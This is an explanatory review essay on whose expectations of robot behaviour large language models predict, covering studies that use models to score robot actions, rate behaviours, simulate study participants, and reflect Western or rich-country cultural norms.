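# Whose expectations of robots a language model predicts

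## How a language model comes to speak for the people around a robot

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is a research field that relies largely on user studies to learn how people and robots deal with each other. Researchers show people a robot, or a video or written description of one, and record what they do and how they rate the robot. Much of the field concerns manners, such as whether a robot that has dropped a box should apologise or carry on, or how near it should stop when it brings someone a drink. Proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from each other, now also covers the distances they keep from robots.

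User studies take time and money, and a robot soon meets situations that no study covered. Since about 2022, roboticists have also been able to ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, what people would want from a robot. It will produce an answer to almost any such question. An answer used in place of asking people is a predicted preference. Roboticists can't tell from the answer alone whether it matches what most people everywhere expect, what Americans expect, an average that suits nobody in particular, or the wishes of the woman whose kitchen the robot is in.

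### What a model learns, and from whom

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Training on text from the web adjusts the model until its probabilities fit what people wrote. People write a good deal about bad manners, so the model also learns patterns in how they judge conduct. But the training text reflects only the people who wrote it, and only what they thought was worth writing down.

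A model that has had only this training is awkward to consult. When Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) put rating questions to a base version of GPT-3 for *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, they got further questions back, so they had to end each prompt with the words "I choose the score". Chat models give a usable answer because of a later round of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did it. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a contractor would prefer, and then adjusted the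 language model to score well with it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The paper's section "Who are we aligning to?" describes whose preferences shaped the model. The contractors were mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but because of cost most comparisons went to only one contractor, so most disagreements were not recorded. The judgments also depended on the researchers' instructions and on the choice of prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The company had picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have fitted the model to a "specific human reference group", and they say that where contractors disagree, the average contractor's preference may not be the right target.

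InstructGPT is old by now, and the percentages for its labellers are weak evidence about who the labellers behind a 2026 model are. But a language model still learns first from text by whoever happened to write it, and then from the judgments of whoever a company happened to hire. Those judgments are mostly about writing and question answering, and hardly any are about robots.

### Scoring a fixed list of actions

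Robot designers consult such a model in three main ways, and the most mechanical of them comes from SayCan, a system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google. Their starting point was that free text is a poor robot command. Ask a model how a robot would bring someone an apple, and it may propose a trip to a nearby store. So they gave the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and used the language model only to score the list. The rule is:

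score(option) = p(option | instruction) × p(the robot succeeds at the option | its present state)

The language model supplies the left-hand factor, which is the probability of the option's description as a continuation of the instruction. The other factor comes from the robot's training. The robot carries out the option with the highest product, adds that step to the prompt and scores the list again.

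SayCan had a robot fetch and tidy things in a kitchen. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) applies SayCan's rule to social choices, including how far from a person to stand. The prompt lists the robot's options as CLOSE, MODERATE or FAR and ends just where the chosen distance should come. Suppose the model gives CLOSE the highest probability, but the robot is clumsy and often bumps into people when it tries to stop close to them.

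| Option | p(option \| instruction) | Chance the robot can do it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| MODERATE | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| FAR | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |

The robot in the example stands at a moderate distance. Azeem and colleagues set the chance of success to 1 for every option, which leaves only the language model's contribution. Under that assumption, the robot would stand close instead.

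The 0.50 is the probability that CLOSE is the next word in a text like this, not the share of people who want the robot near them. Even if it were that share, the rule uses only the most probable option, so the other half of the population would have no influence on where the robot stands. The designer also writes the list of options. It doesn't include having the robot ask first, so the probabilities can't reflect the views of people who would prefer that.

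The prompts contain a slot for a description such as "a German person" or "an older adult". If the designer leaves it at "a person", the model gives a default prediction, which is its answer when the prompt names no country, group or kind of person. Filling the slot gives a named-group prediction. If the three probabilities for a German person were 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 (invented again), even a robot that worked perfectly would move back to MODERATE, whether or not Germans want it to. Azeem and colleagues also tried two endings for the prompt, one about the distance the person would prefer and one about the distance the robot will use. Only the first literally calls for a prediction of someone's preference, though a robot could act on either.

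### Rating a described behaviour

A designer can instead describe something a robot does and have the model rate it. In one prompt from Wachowiak and colleagues, a robot fails to grasp a box and throws it off the table, and the model rates from 1 to 5 how much it agrees that the robot should say what it is going to do next. In other prompts, the proposed response to the same accident is an apology, a request for help or silence. In another series, a robot nurse brings an ill boy a big present, and the model rates how desirable that is from −5 to 5. The researchers put each item in its own prompt because models that received the whole list tended to give every item the same score. Ratings preserve how close the second-best option came, which the SayCan rule discards.

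Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, also let the robot act on such ratings. "Zero-shot" means that they collected no new human data to build their model of the person. In one prompt, they described a living room with six people in it, gave the radius of the group that four of them formed, and asked how appropriate it was for the robot to vacuum in the direction it was facing. In other prompts, they asked how far a person would trust the robot after watching it fail or succeed at a task. They fed predicted trust into the planner that chose the robot's next move, so an error in the prediction could directly change what the robot did. They tested this first in a simulated table-clearing task and then in an experiment on passing utensils with 65 participants. The models they used, which date from 2022, were sensitive to small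 changes in prompt syntax and did worst on questions that depended on spatial or numerical reasoning, which is a problem for a system meant to judge distances.

The wording of a rating prompt also determines whose rating the model is asked for, often without the designer noticing. Wachowiak and colleagues told chat models that they were participants in a research experiment and asked "How desirable do you rate" a behaviour, without mentioning a country. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked for the average rating that respondents in the United States would give. The first prompt yields a default prediction and the second a named-group prediction of a mean, so success at one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

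### Standing in for participants

The most ambitious use of a language model is to replace the human participants in a study. A researcher writes a set of personas, runs the questionnaire or task once for each, and analyses the output as if it came from participants. *UnexpectedParrots*, a 2026 paper on testing study designs in simulation, describes personas made from a few demographic facts as well as agents that researchers based on two-hour interviews with a thousand people.

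An example close to robotics is *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 people crossed a street in front of a real self-driving car. The car either stopped or drove on, and it signalled its intention with a light strip, with animated eyes or not at all. The researchers then built 20 personas, each modelled on one participant, in a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) and ran the same task on video. The two groups' average crossing times were 5.25 and 5.07 seconds, and their trust ratings were comparable. However, the personas were overconfident, and their behaviour varied less than the participants'.

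Five researchers whom Gui and colleagues interviewed could see themselves using such personas to explore an unfamiliar topic or pilot a study. They also suggested simulating people who are hard to recruit, such as children, the elderly and people with disabilities. This last idea goes well beyond the evidence. Each persona in the experiment had a real counterpart, so the researchers could compare the two and find errors. Those who use personas because they can't recruit real people would have no such comparison to check them against.

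A persona description also does not determine the answer. *UnexpectedParrots* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the same description produced significantly different response patterns in different models. For that reason, *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) interprets any simulated response relative to the configuration that produced it. The same paper distinguishes researchers who run human studies on models to learn about people from those who do so to learn about the models. For the second group, which includes Wachowiak and colleagues, a poor resemblance to human responses is a finding rather than a flaw in the method.

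### Three questions inside "whose"

"Whose expectations does the model predict?" combines several questions that need different evidence. One is which population the model's answer resembles when the prompt names none. To answer it, a researcher has to compare this default prediction with answers for many populations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) made this comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using four models, 150 everyday scenarios and 90 societies. The default was closest to the same model's answers for the United States in three models, and second closest in the fourth. Those answers may or may not match what Americans expect.

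A model's accuracy about a named group is separate from its default leaning. It could lean towards one country by default and still describe Japan well when the prompt mentions Japan, or it could give a different answer for every country and get most of them wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires data from the people named.

Predicting a group's average rating is different from predicting one member's rating. Strimling and colleagues note that their models estimated a group average, while each participant gave a personal rating. A model can therefore come closer to the average than any participant does, as GPT-4.5 did in their study, and still fail to predict how participants differ. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSocialBench*, describe a case where this would matter in a home. A companion robot is low on battery and has a task in about 25 minutes that requires it to move. Of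 17 respondents, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to go and dock, and 12 thought it appropriate to stay quietly with the user. Asked for a first choice, 11 of the 16 who gave a valid one picked docking and one picked quiet company. Over all 210 scenarios, the most common first choice took on average 51.5 per cent of the votes. To account for this kind of disagreement, Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, predict a separate appropriateness score for each user, much as a film service predicts ratings.

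### Level, spread and pattern

Even for groups, "accurate" has several meanings. Suppose people in three societies rate how acceptable it is for a robot to join a conversation uninvited, from −2.5 to 2.5, and a designer lets the robot join in any society where the predicted rating is above 0.5.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Where the robot joins in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured means | −1 | 0 | 1 | C |
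| Level wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |
| Spread wrong | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | nowhere |
| Pattern wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |

The level is the average rating, and in the second row it is a full point too high. The spread is the size of the differences between groups. Eriksson and colleagues measure it by the standard deviation across societies, and in the third row it is 40 per cent of the true figure. Predicting smaller differences than those measured is called compression. The pattern is which groups rate higher and which lower, and a correlation across societies captures it. The correlation is +1 in the third row, where the order and proportions are right. It is −1 in the last row, where the spread is exactly right but the order is reversed, so the robot intrudes on the people who mind most.

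Correlation does not measure differences in level or spread, so the second and third rows would both show a perfect correlation even though the robot misbehaves in B or holds back in C. A strong reported correlation between models and people therefore does not rule out such errors.

None of these measures shows how much the members of a group disagree. Society B's mean of 0 could come from general indifference, or from half its members answering −2 and the other half 2. If the society is split, a model that returns something near 0 for every persona from B gets the mean right but misses the disagreement. Giving near-identical answers for the members of a group whose real members disagree is called flattening. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites earlier findings that synthetic averages can resemble human ones even when variation and subgroup patterns do not.

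Researchers who study predicted preferences tend towards one of four views. The shared-norm view is that models have learned from text the norms of conduct that most people share, and that a robot can rely on them. The Western-norm view is that models have learned the outlook of Western, English-speaking societies, so their default predictions are wrongly presented as everyone's. The steering view is that the default matters little, because a designer can name any group in the prompt and get that group's norm, a possibility that Ouyang and colleagues raised in 2022. The no-substitute view, which Azeem and colleagues trace to a critique by Agnew and colleagues, is that imitating participants defeats the purpose of research meant to include and understand people, so designers have to ask the people concerned.

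## The case that models capture a widely shared sense of good robot behaviour

The shared-norm view holds that people largely agree about how a robot should behave, and that language models have learned these norms from text. The norms include, for example, that a robot should apologise after a mistake and should not drive between two people who are talking. If both claims hold, a designer can safely leave the country out of a prompt, because the answer would be much the same for everyone.

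User studies give some support to the claim that people share a sense of good robot behaviour. For *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The robot did nothing in one version and shook its head in another, and participants wanted an explanation in every version. For *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in situations such as making errors, breaching social norms and succeeding. Except after a success, an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did was always among the two highest-rated responses. The researchers found no significant correlations between personal factors, such as someone's general attitude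 towards robots, and the responses that person preferred.

There is also some reason to expect that what a model has learned about human manners will apply to robots. According to research summarised in Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, people explain a robot's behaviour with the same everyday ideas about beliefs, desires and intentions that they apply to each other. People in different countries may also judge robots similarly. A publication list at Brown University includes a 2021 paper by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz that compared how people in the United States and Japan blame robots in moral dilemmas and described the judgements as parallel. However, that comparison covers only one kind of judgement in two countries, and the larger studies of explanations pooled all their participants.

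### Three user studies, rerun on language models

In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues tested the claim about models by giving five of them the material from three user studies. The models, all old by now, were the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and the base version of GPT-3.

One of the studies was the survey with 186 participants. The models received short descriptions instead of the videos, such as one of a robot that tries to fetch crisps from a place too high for it. The models rated six possible responses from 1 to 5: apologising, explaining why it happened, saying what is happening, announcing the next action, asking for help, and carrying on without comment. For each response, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare a model's ratings of the 16 situations with the participants' ratings. This measure depends only on the order of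 the situations, for example from the one where people most want an apology to the one where they least want it.

GPT-4's correlations averaged 0.82, ranging from 0.66 for carrying on without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. The average was 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.42 for the larger LLaMA-2 and 0.09 for the smaller one. The base GPT-3 gave the same score every time. The participants' answers were not yet public when the researchers ran the models, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

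The other two studies, with 126 and 239 participants, come from de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) and a shorter paper they published in 2018. Participants read short descriptions of behaviour and judged how intentional, surprising and desirable it was. Some read about robots and others about people doing the same things. In one description, an older man with high blood pressure asks his robot nurse for a second cup of coffee and gets tea. GPT-4's correlations with these judgements averaged 0.83. One of the papers printed the behaviours and their ratings in the same table, so Wachowiak and colleagues also tested reworded versions in case the model had seen the table in training. The average fell only slightly, to 0.81.

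| GPT-4's rank correlation with participants | Intentional | Surprising | Desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour by a robot | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same behaviour by a person | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Robot–person difference, for another set of behaviours | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The top two rows are good evidence that GPT-4 had learned, at least broadly, which robot behaviours people find better and worse. The weaker models' scores also suggest this ability grows as models improve.

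### Where GPT-4 and the participants parted

GPT-4's ratings were often too high even when their order was right. It overrated saying what is happening and announcing the next action by an average of 1.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. It usually answered 4 or 5, but people gave ratings between 1 and 3 to many of the situations it rated 4. A robot that announced its next move whenever the predicted rating reached 4 would keep talking when most people would like it to be quiet.

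GPT-4 rated the desirability of robot behaviour 1.3 points too high on a scale from −5 to 5. For example, participants were more ambivalent than GPT-4 about a robot that opens the door of an apartment building and knocks out a fleeing burglar, and about a robot tutor that gives a student the A she needs to pass the semester. GPT-4 also made a mistake in ranking the behaviours, which fits poorly with the shared-norm view. It put too much weight on explanations after a robot had breached a social norm, such as by driving between two people in conversation.

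The last row of the table is the most damaging to this case. De Graaf and Malle had found a set of behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a person performs them. Wachowiak and colleagues had each model rate both versions, subtracted one score from the other, and correlated the differences with the human ones. GPT-4 reached 0.64 for intentionality, the only statistically significant result for any model. For desirability and surprisingness, its differences were almost uncorrelated with the participants'. The models tended to give the same score whether the actor was a robot or a person. The method may explain some of this, since subtracting one whole-number rating from another gives a coarse measure, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-4 had learned how people judge people and was applying it to robots. That would work where people judge robots and humans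 alike, but would be little help to a designer who wants to know when those judgements differ.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a score made the results slightly worse in all three experiments, by 0.12 to 0.24. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that the questions call for intuition and can't be answered by logic. Many current models reason by default before they answer, so this finding in particular needs replicating.

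A robot also doesn't receive written descriptions of its own mistakes. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 with vision about eight frames from each video and a transcript of the dialogue, it described only half of the videos correctly. It mistook an image of an empty box for a successful grasp, and it missed that a robot had driven so close to people that they had to step out of its way. Its average correlation with participants fell to 0.57. The model was a preview version from February 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what vision models can do now. The result is still useful because it shows that a model that has learned a norm can fail to detect when a robot is breaking it.

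### Judging rooms and predicting trust

Zhang and Soh had encountered the same problem a year earlier with text alone. They took household scenes from MANNERS-DB, a data set in which 15 annotators rated how appropriate a robot's action was in each simulated scene, from 1 to 5. They turned the scenes into text and gave them to two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the smaller FLAN-T5. Neither model had any further training, yet their typical errors (0.737 and 0.739 of a scale point) were slightly smaller than those of a model built for this data set (0.764).

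Zhang and Soh also reduced every rating to acceptable or unacceptable. Davinci's verdict matched that of the majority of annotators 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for the average annotator. This may be the best single result for the shared-norm view, since the model predicted the majority's verdict about as well as the average annotator did. But agreement among the annotators was limited, with the average annotator disagreeing with the majority in roughly a quarter of cases.

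Davinci's agreement with the majority of annotators varied widely by action. It was 96 per cent for scenes where the robot carried small objects, but only 56 per cent for vacuuming and 52 per cent for mopping. Its answers approved of nearly everything, and in more than half of the mopping scenes it approved, most annotators disapproved. Zhang and Soh examined the 89 errors for vacuuming and mopping and found 56 in which the robot plainly invaded someone's personal space. When they asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, both got all 56 wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, davinci got 15 right. In one failure, it worked out that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away but concluded that a working area of 2 metres would not affect them.

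The models were better at predicting trust. A data set of 189 cases recorded how far people trusted a robot with various tasks before and after watching it succeed or fail at others. Davinci predicted the later ratings about as accurately as a specialised model (average errors of 0.158 and 0.159). FLAN-T5 at first mostly repeated the person's earlier rating, but its error fell from 0.211 to 0.165 after the researchers rearranged the prompt.

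The utensil-passing experiment used such predictions to plan a robot's actions. Participants didn't know that the robot could safely hand over a spatula, a whisk and scissors but would always drop the knife. If a participant let it pass the first two items, the planner used davinci's predictions of trust and had the robot fumble the scissors on purpose, so that the participant would take the knife themselves. Of the 32 people who dealt with this robot, 9 let it pass the knife, compared with 21 of the 33 who dealt with a robot that ignored trust and never fumbled on purpose.

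The participants came from a university campus in Singapore, which makes the result a little more interesting for the question of whose expectations a model predicts. Hesitating to let a robot pass a knife after seeing it mishandle scissors is a strong candidate for a widely shared reaction. Still, a plan that ignores trust is easy to beat, and the participants only watched videos. Some also reasoned in ways the model had missed. Five fetched the whisk themselves and then trusted the robot with the knife, explaining that the knife's handle was more like that of the spatula, which they had already seen the robot pass.

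### Models of 2026

Xu and colleagues came closest to a rerun with current models when they gave 210 companion-robot scenarios to 100 people and seven models from 2026. The human questionnaire was in Chinese. Each scenario listed things the robot could do, and participants marked which were appropriate, which were inappropriate, and which one they would choose first. Each model answered every scenario under 16 personality descriptions, and the researchers took its most frequent choice for each scenario as its prediction.

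| Method | Matches a person's first choice | Person finds it appropriate | Person finds it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| Most popular action in other scenarios | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| Seven models combined | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol matched 41 per cent of people's first choices without seeing any of the human answers. Those choices differed so much that even always giving the most popular one in each scenario would have matched only 49.1 per cent. A robot that followed the model would have done something the person had marked as inappropriate about one time in nine. Supporters of the shared-norm view can fairly argue that people have many different favourites but agree a good deal about what is acceptable, and that models capture this agreement.

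Xu and colleagues sorted the actions into seven categories and compared how often models and Chinese-speaking respondents chose each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was closest to the respondents and Qwen3.8-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was furthest away, so the models' nationality does not readily explain the results. Qwen had the robot keep quietly to itself or sit with the user in 32.6 per cent of cases, more than twice the human share of 15.4 per cent. The researchers caution that these differences apply to their scenarios and prompts, not to the models in general.

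This study can't show whether GPT-4's particular errors persist, because its scenarios are new and text-only, and none compares a robot with a person doing the same thing.

### What a rank correlation leaves open

The claim about models has so far held up fairly well for broad judgements about described situations. The claim that people widely share a sense of good robot behaviour is harder to establish, and a high correlation does little to support it. Wachowiak and colleagues report how many people took part in each of the three studies but not where they lived, and the public description of the 186-person survey's data doesn't give their countries. The researchers compared the models with all the participants together. The missing location information is harmless if people everywhere agree about robots, but then that agreement is an assumption, which the correlation can't prove.

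A small example shows why. When there are no ties, the rank correlation of n items is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose group A ranks five scenarios 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and group B ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The last two scenarios differ by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A model that copied group A exactly would therefore correlate at 0.9 with group B. A researcher who had surveyed only B would report a strong match with human judgement, and would have no way of telling that it was a perfect match with somebody else's.

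A high correlation across sixteen situations is compatible with much larger disagreements. Two populations could rank seven neighbouring situations in exactly opposite order, agree about the other nine, and still correlate at 0.84, which is more than GPT-4's average with the participants. A model that correlates at 0.82 with one of these populations could correlate with the other anywhere from about 0.37 to almost 1. GPT-4 may have been a better predictor of some population outside the survey than of the 186 participants.

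A constant error in level doesn't change a correlation, so GPT-4 could correlate at 0.78 with participants on announcing the next action while badly overestimating how much they wanted to hear it. Constant differences between groups of people don't change it either. If one country wanted robots to speak up far more than another, but both agreed about when speaking up mattered most, their rankings would be identical.

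Correlating a model's ratings with average human ratings is an accepted check in other fields too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists it among the ways researchers have validated simulated participants. It also lists a more informative design, in which researchers simulated members of several small-scale societies in economic games, compared them with ethnographic records, and tested whether the simulated groups differed from one another. An equivalent study of robots would have several populations rate the same behaviours and compare the model with each of them. Without such a study, the prompt and the survey can at least concern the same population, as they did when Strimling and colleagues tested predictions of everyday norms in the United States.

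### One answer where people gave many

Wachowiak and colleagues took only the most likely answer from each model, and they point out that a group of participants produces a distribution of answers. A model's simulated answer can also change with the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format, according to research cited in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*.

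Taking more answers from a model only partly reproduces the variety in human answers. Zhang and Soh took the probabilities their models gave to each of the five ratings and compared their entropy, a measure of spread, with that of the annotators' ratings. Davinci's distributions had roughly half to two thirds of the human entropy, while FLAN-T5's exceeded it. In Xu and colleagues' scenarios, people's responses contained 4.68 different first choices on average, while the same number of model responses contained between 2.06 and 3.46, despite the 16 personalities. Some of the human variety is probably noise. When participants met one scenario a second time, 56 of 99 made a different first choice, though a single repeated question can't distinguish inattention from a real change of mind.

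Some tests reward a model for giving less varied answers than people do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a comparison across economic games in which a random answer from a language model was more probable, under the distribution of human answers, than a random human answer was. A model can achieve this by always giving the most common answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of people choose one option and 40 per cent choose the other. A model that always picks the majority option gives answers with a probability of 0.60, while a randomly chosen person's answer has an expected probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52.

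Minority interpretations of a robot's behaviour can matter because the people who hold them may treat the robot differently. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 participants watched someone try to trick a robot by moving a ball while it was looking away. Only 19 per cent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that it was being deceived. Those participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation task. A model that gave the majority's interpretation would be right about most participants but would miss the group that went on to negotiate differently.

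A benchmark can remove such disagreement before any model is tested. The labels for socially appropriate behaviour in *RobotEQ* (2026) come from seven undergraduate and master's students, whom the researchers trained and then selected for reliability with a test. Three of them judged each behaviour, and the majority decided the label. If 60 per cent of some population approved of a behaviour, three people drawn from it at random would reject it about 35 times in 100, and the label would not record the split in either case. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model's answers match the majority judgements of a small group of trained students, who may not be typical of other people.

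*GRACE* (2024) applies the shared-norm view more selectively. It trains a classifier to predict, for each scene, whether human annotators would agree about what the robot should do. When the classifier predicts agreement, the robot relies on the language model's prediction. Otherwise, a second model adjusts that prediction using people's explanations of their ratings, such as that someone in the room is busy or that the robot is too close. This makes sensible use of what models are good at, but it depends on who the annotators are. If they all came from one country, the classifier would count a scene as settled whenever they agreed, even if people in another country would all have said the opposite.

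## The case that models speak for Western, English-language norms

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes them as more individualistic and more trusting of strangers than most of humanity, and less inclined to conform or to respect authority. On the Western-norm view, a model's default predictions mostly describe what WEIRD people expect, so a robot in Jordan or Ghana that acted on them would follow WEIRD norms rather than local ones.

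Most HRI study participants whose nationality is known come from the same few countries, so the studies that roboticists use to check a model may also share its tilt.

### How a tilt could get into the answers

The argument begins with the training text. As Atari and colleagues point out, people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, use the internet, or produce text that AI companies can easily collect. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Joshi and colleagues that English and a few other European and East Asian languages account for most of the resources in language technology. Thousands of other languages have hardly any.

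The share of training text that each society writes could change a model's prediction even if nobody's opinion changes. As a simplified example, suppose that 70 per cent of writers in society A approve of a robot that speaks to strangers first, but only 10 per cent of writers in society B do. If each society wrote half of the training text, the model would learn an approval rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40 per cent, and its most probable answer would be that the robot should wait. If A wrote 80 per cent of the text, the rate would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58 per cent, and the most probable answer would be that the robot should speak first.

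The people who write and rate sample answers could also tilt a model's answers, because societies differ in what they count as rude or harmful. "Western" describes the InstructGPT contractors imperfectly, since some of them lived in Southeast Asia. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. GPT-3.5, whose training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave much more secular answers than GPT-3. They suggest that the raters' values may have contributed. This explanation remains a guess, because GPT-4's answers were back near the global average and OpenAI has disclosed little about the training data of any model after GPT-3.

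The language of the prompt might matter too, since a question in English could draw mostly on what English speakers have written. The evidence for this is weaker. In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, MacAndrew (2026) reports from an interview with Atari that his team repeated its analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and the results hardly changed. Spanish is a fairly mild test because it is also a Western language. But Naous and colleagues, whose work Plum and colleagues summarise, found that models working in Arabic still favoured Western references. Tao and colleagues also cite research covering 14 countries and languages in which asking in the local language did not bring a model's answers into line with national surveys. A roboticist in Cairo therefore can't rely on an Arabic prompt to get answers that reflect Egyptian norms.

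### Values surveys with a model as the respondent

Most of the evidence for a Western tilt comes from giving models a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. Atari and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The survey's interviewers ask representative samples of adults about subjects such as religion, trust, politics and family. Atari and colleagues put the same questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collected 1,000 answers to each, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data.

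The model's answers were most like those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least like those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. For the main analysis, the researchers gave each nation a similarity score by correlating its average answers with the model's across all the variables. They then compared these scores with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, meaning that the model's answers were generally less like a nation's the further its culture was from that of the United States.

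The data fit a tilt towards rich countries at least as well as a tilt towards Western ones, so "Western" may not be the best word. The similarity scores correlated even more strongly with national income per head and with the United Nations' index of human development (0.85 for both). In some respects the model was also an outlier among the human populations, and the United States was only the closest to it.

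Atari and colleagues also ran two short psychological tests. In one, the model chose the two most closely related words from a set of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because one is used on the other. Among 31 populations, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

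In the other test, the model had to list ten ways "an average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, whereas people in many other societies would mention family ties and social roles. This test is the closest to a robot designer's default prompt, because it asks about a person without naming a country. The preprint dates from 2023 and the model it tested is long out of date, so the claim that newer models behave the same way rests largely on Atari's remarks to MacAndrew.

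Tao and colleagues used fewer questions but more countries. They took the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to place countries by two scores. One score runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers told each model that it was "an average human being", or used one of nine similar phrases, and placed its answers on the same map. They measured how much a model's answers differed from a country's by the straight-line distance between them.

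On the map, GPT-4o, the newest of the five models, was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but about 4 from Jordan, Libya and Ghana. All five leaned towards self-expression values, but they differed on the other axis, with GPT-4o on the secular side and GPT-4-turbo on the traditional side.

### What changed when the prompt named a country

Tao and colleagues then repeated the questions with cultural prompting, telling the model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o's answers closer to the survey results for 71 per cent of the countries and territories, and GPT-4-turbo's for 81 per cent.

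| GPT-4o's distance from people in | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| All 107 countries and territories, on average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

The Jordanian result supports the hope that a few words in a prompt can correct the tilt, but the Finnish result is stranger. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 units from Finnish opinion, yet when the researchers asked it to answer as a Finn, its answers were 2.43 units away. They had therefore moved by at least 2.23 units, more than the average error that remained after prompting. A model's default answers can thus match a population's opinions even if the model can't describe that population accurately when asked.

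*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) covers newer models, though only six countries. Luther and Brown gave eight models 24 questions from a survey based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, on topics such as what makes an ideal job and whether subordinates fear contradicting their boss. They ran each version 50 times. The answers yield scores on six dimensions, including individualism and deference to power, and a model's distance from a country is the sum of the differences between their six scores.

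When the prompt didn't name a country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States, with DeepSeek-V3.1 52 points away and GPT-5 87. However, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was far from all six countries. The total distance across all eight models was only slightly larger for Iran than for the United States, so the models were less American overall than the paper's title suggests.

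| Total distance of eight models from | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,028 | 892 |
| Iran | 1,129 | 1,169 |
| India | 1,276 | 991 |
| France | 1,310 | 1,489 |
| Japan | 1,675 | 1,355 |
| China | 1,677 | 1,388 |

Naming the country in the prompt made the models' answers more accurate for four of the six countries but less accurate for France. When asked to answer for France, all eight models gave answers closer to the American survey results than to the French ones, by an average of 72 points. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had been closer to the French results before the prompt named France. Llama also became less accurate overall, as its total distance from the six countries rose from 699 to 962.

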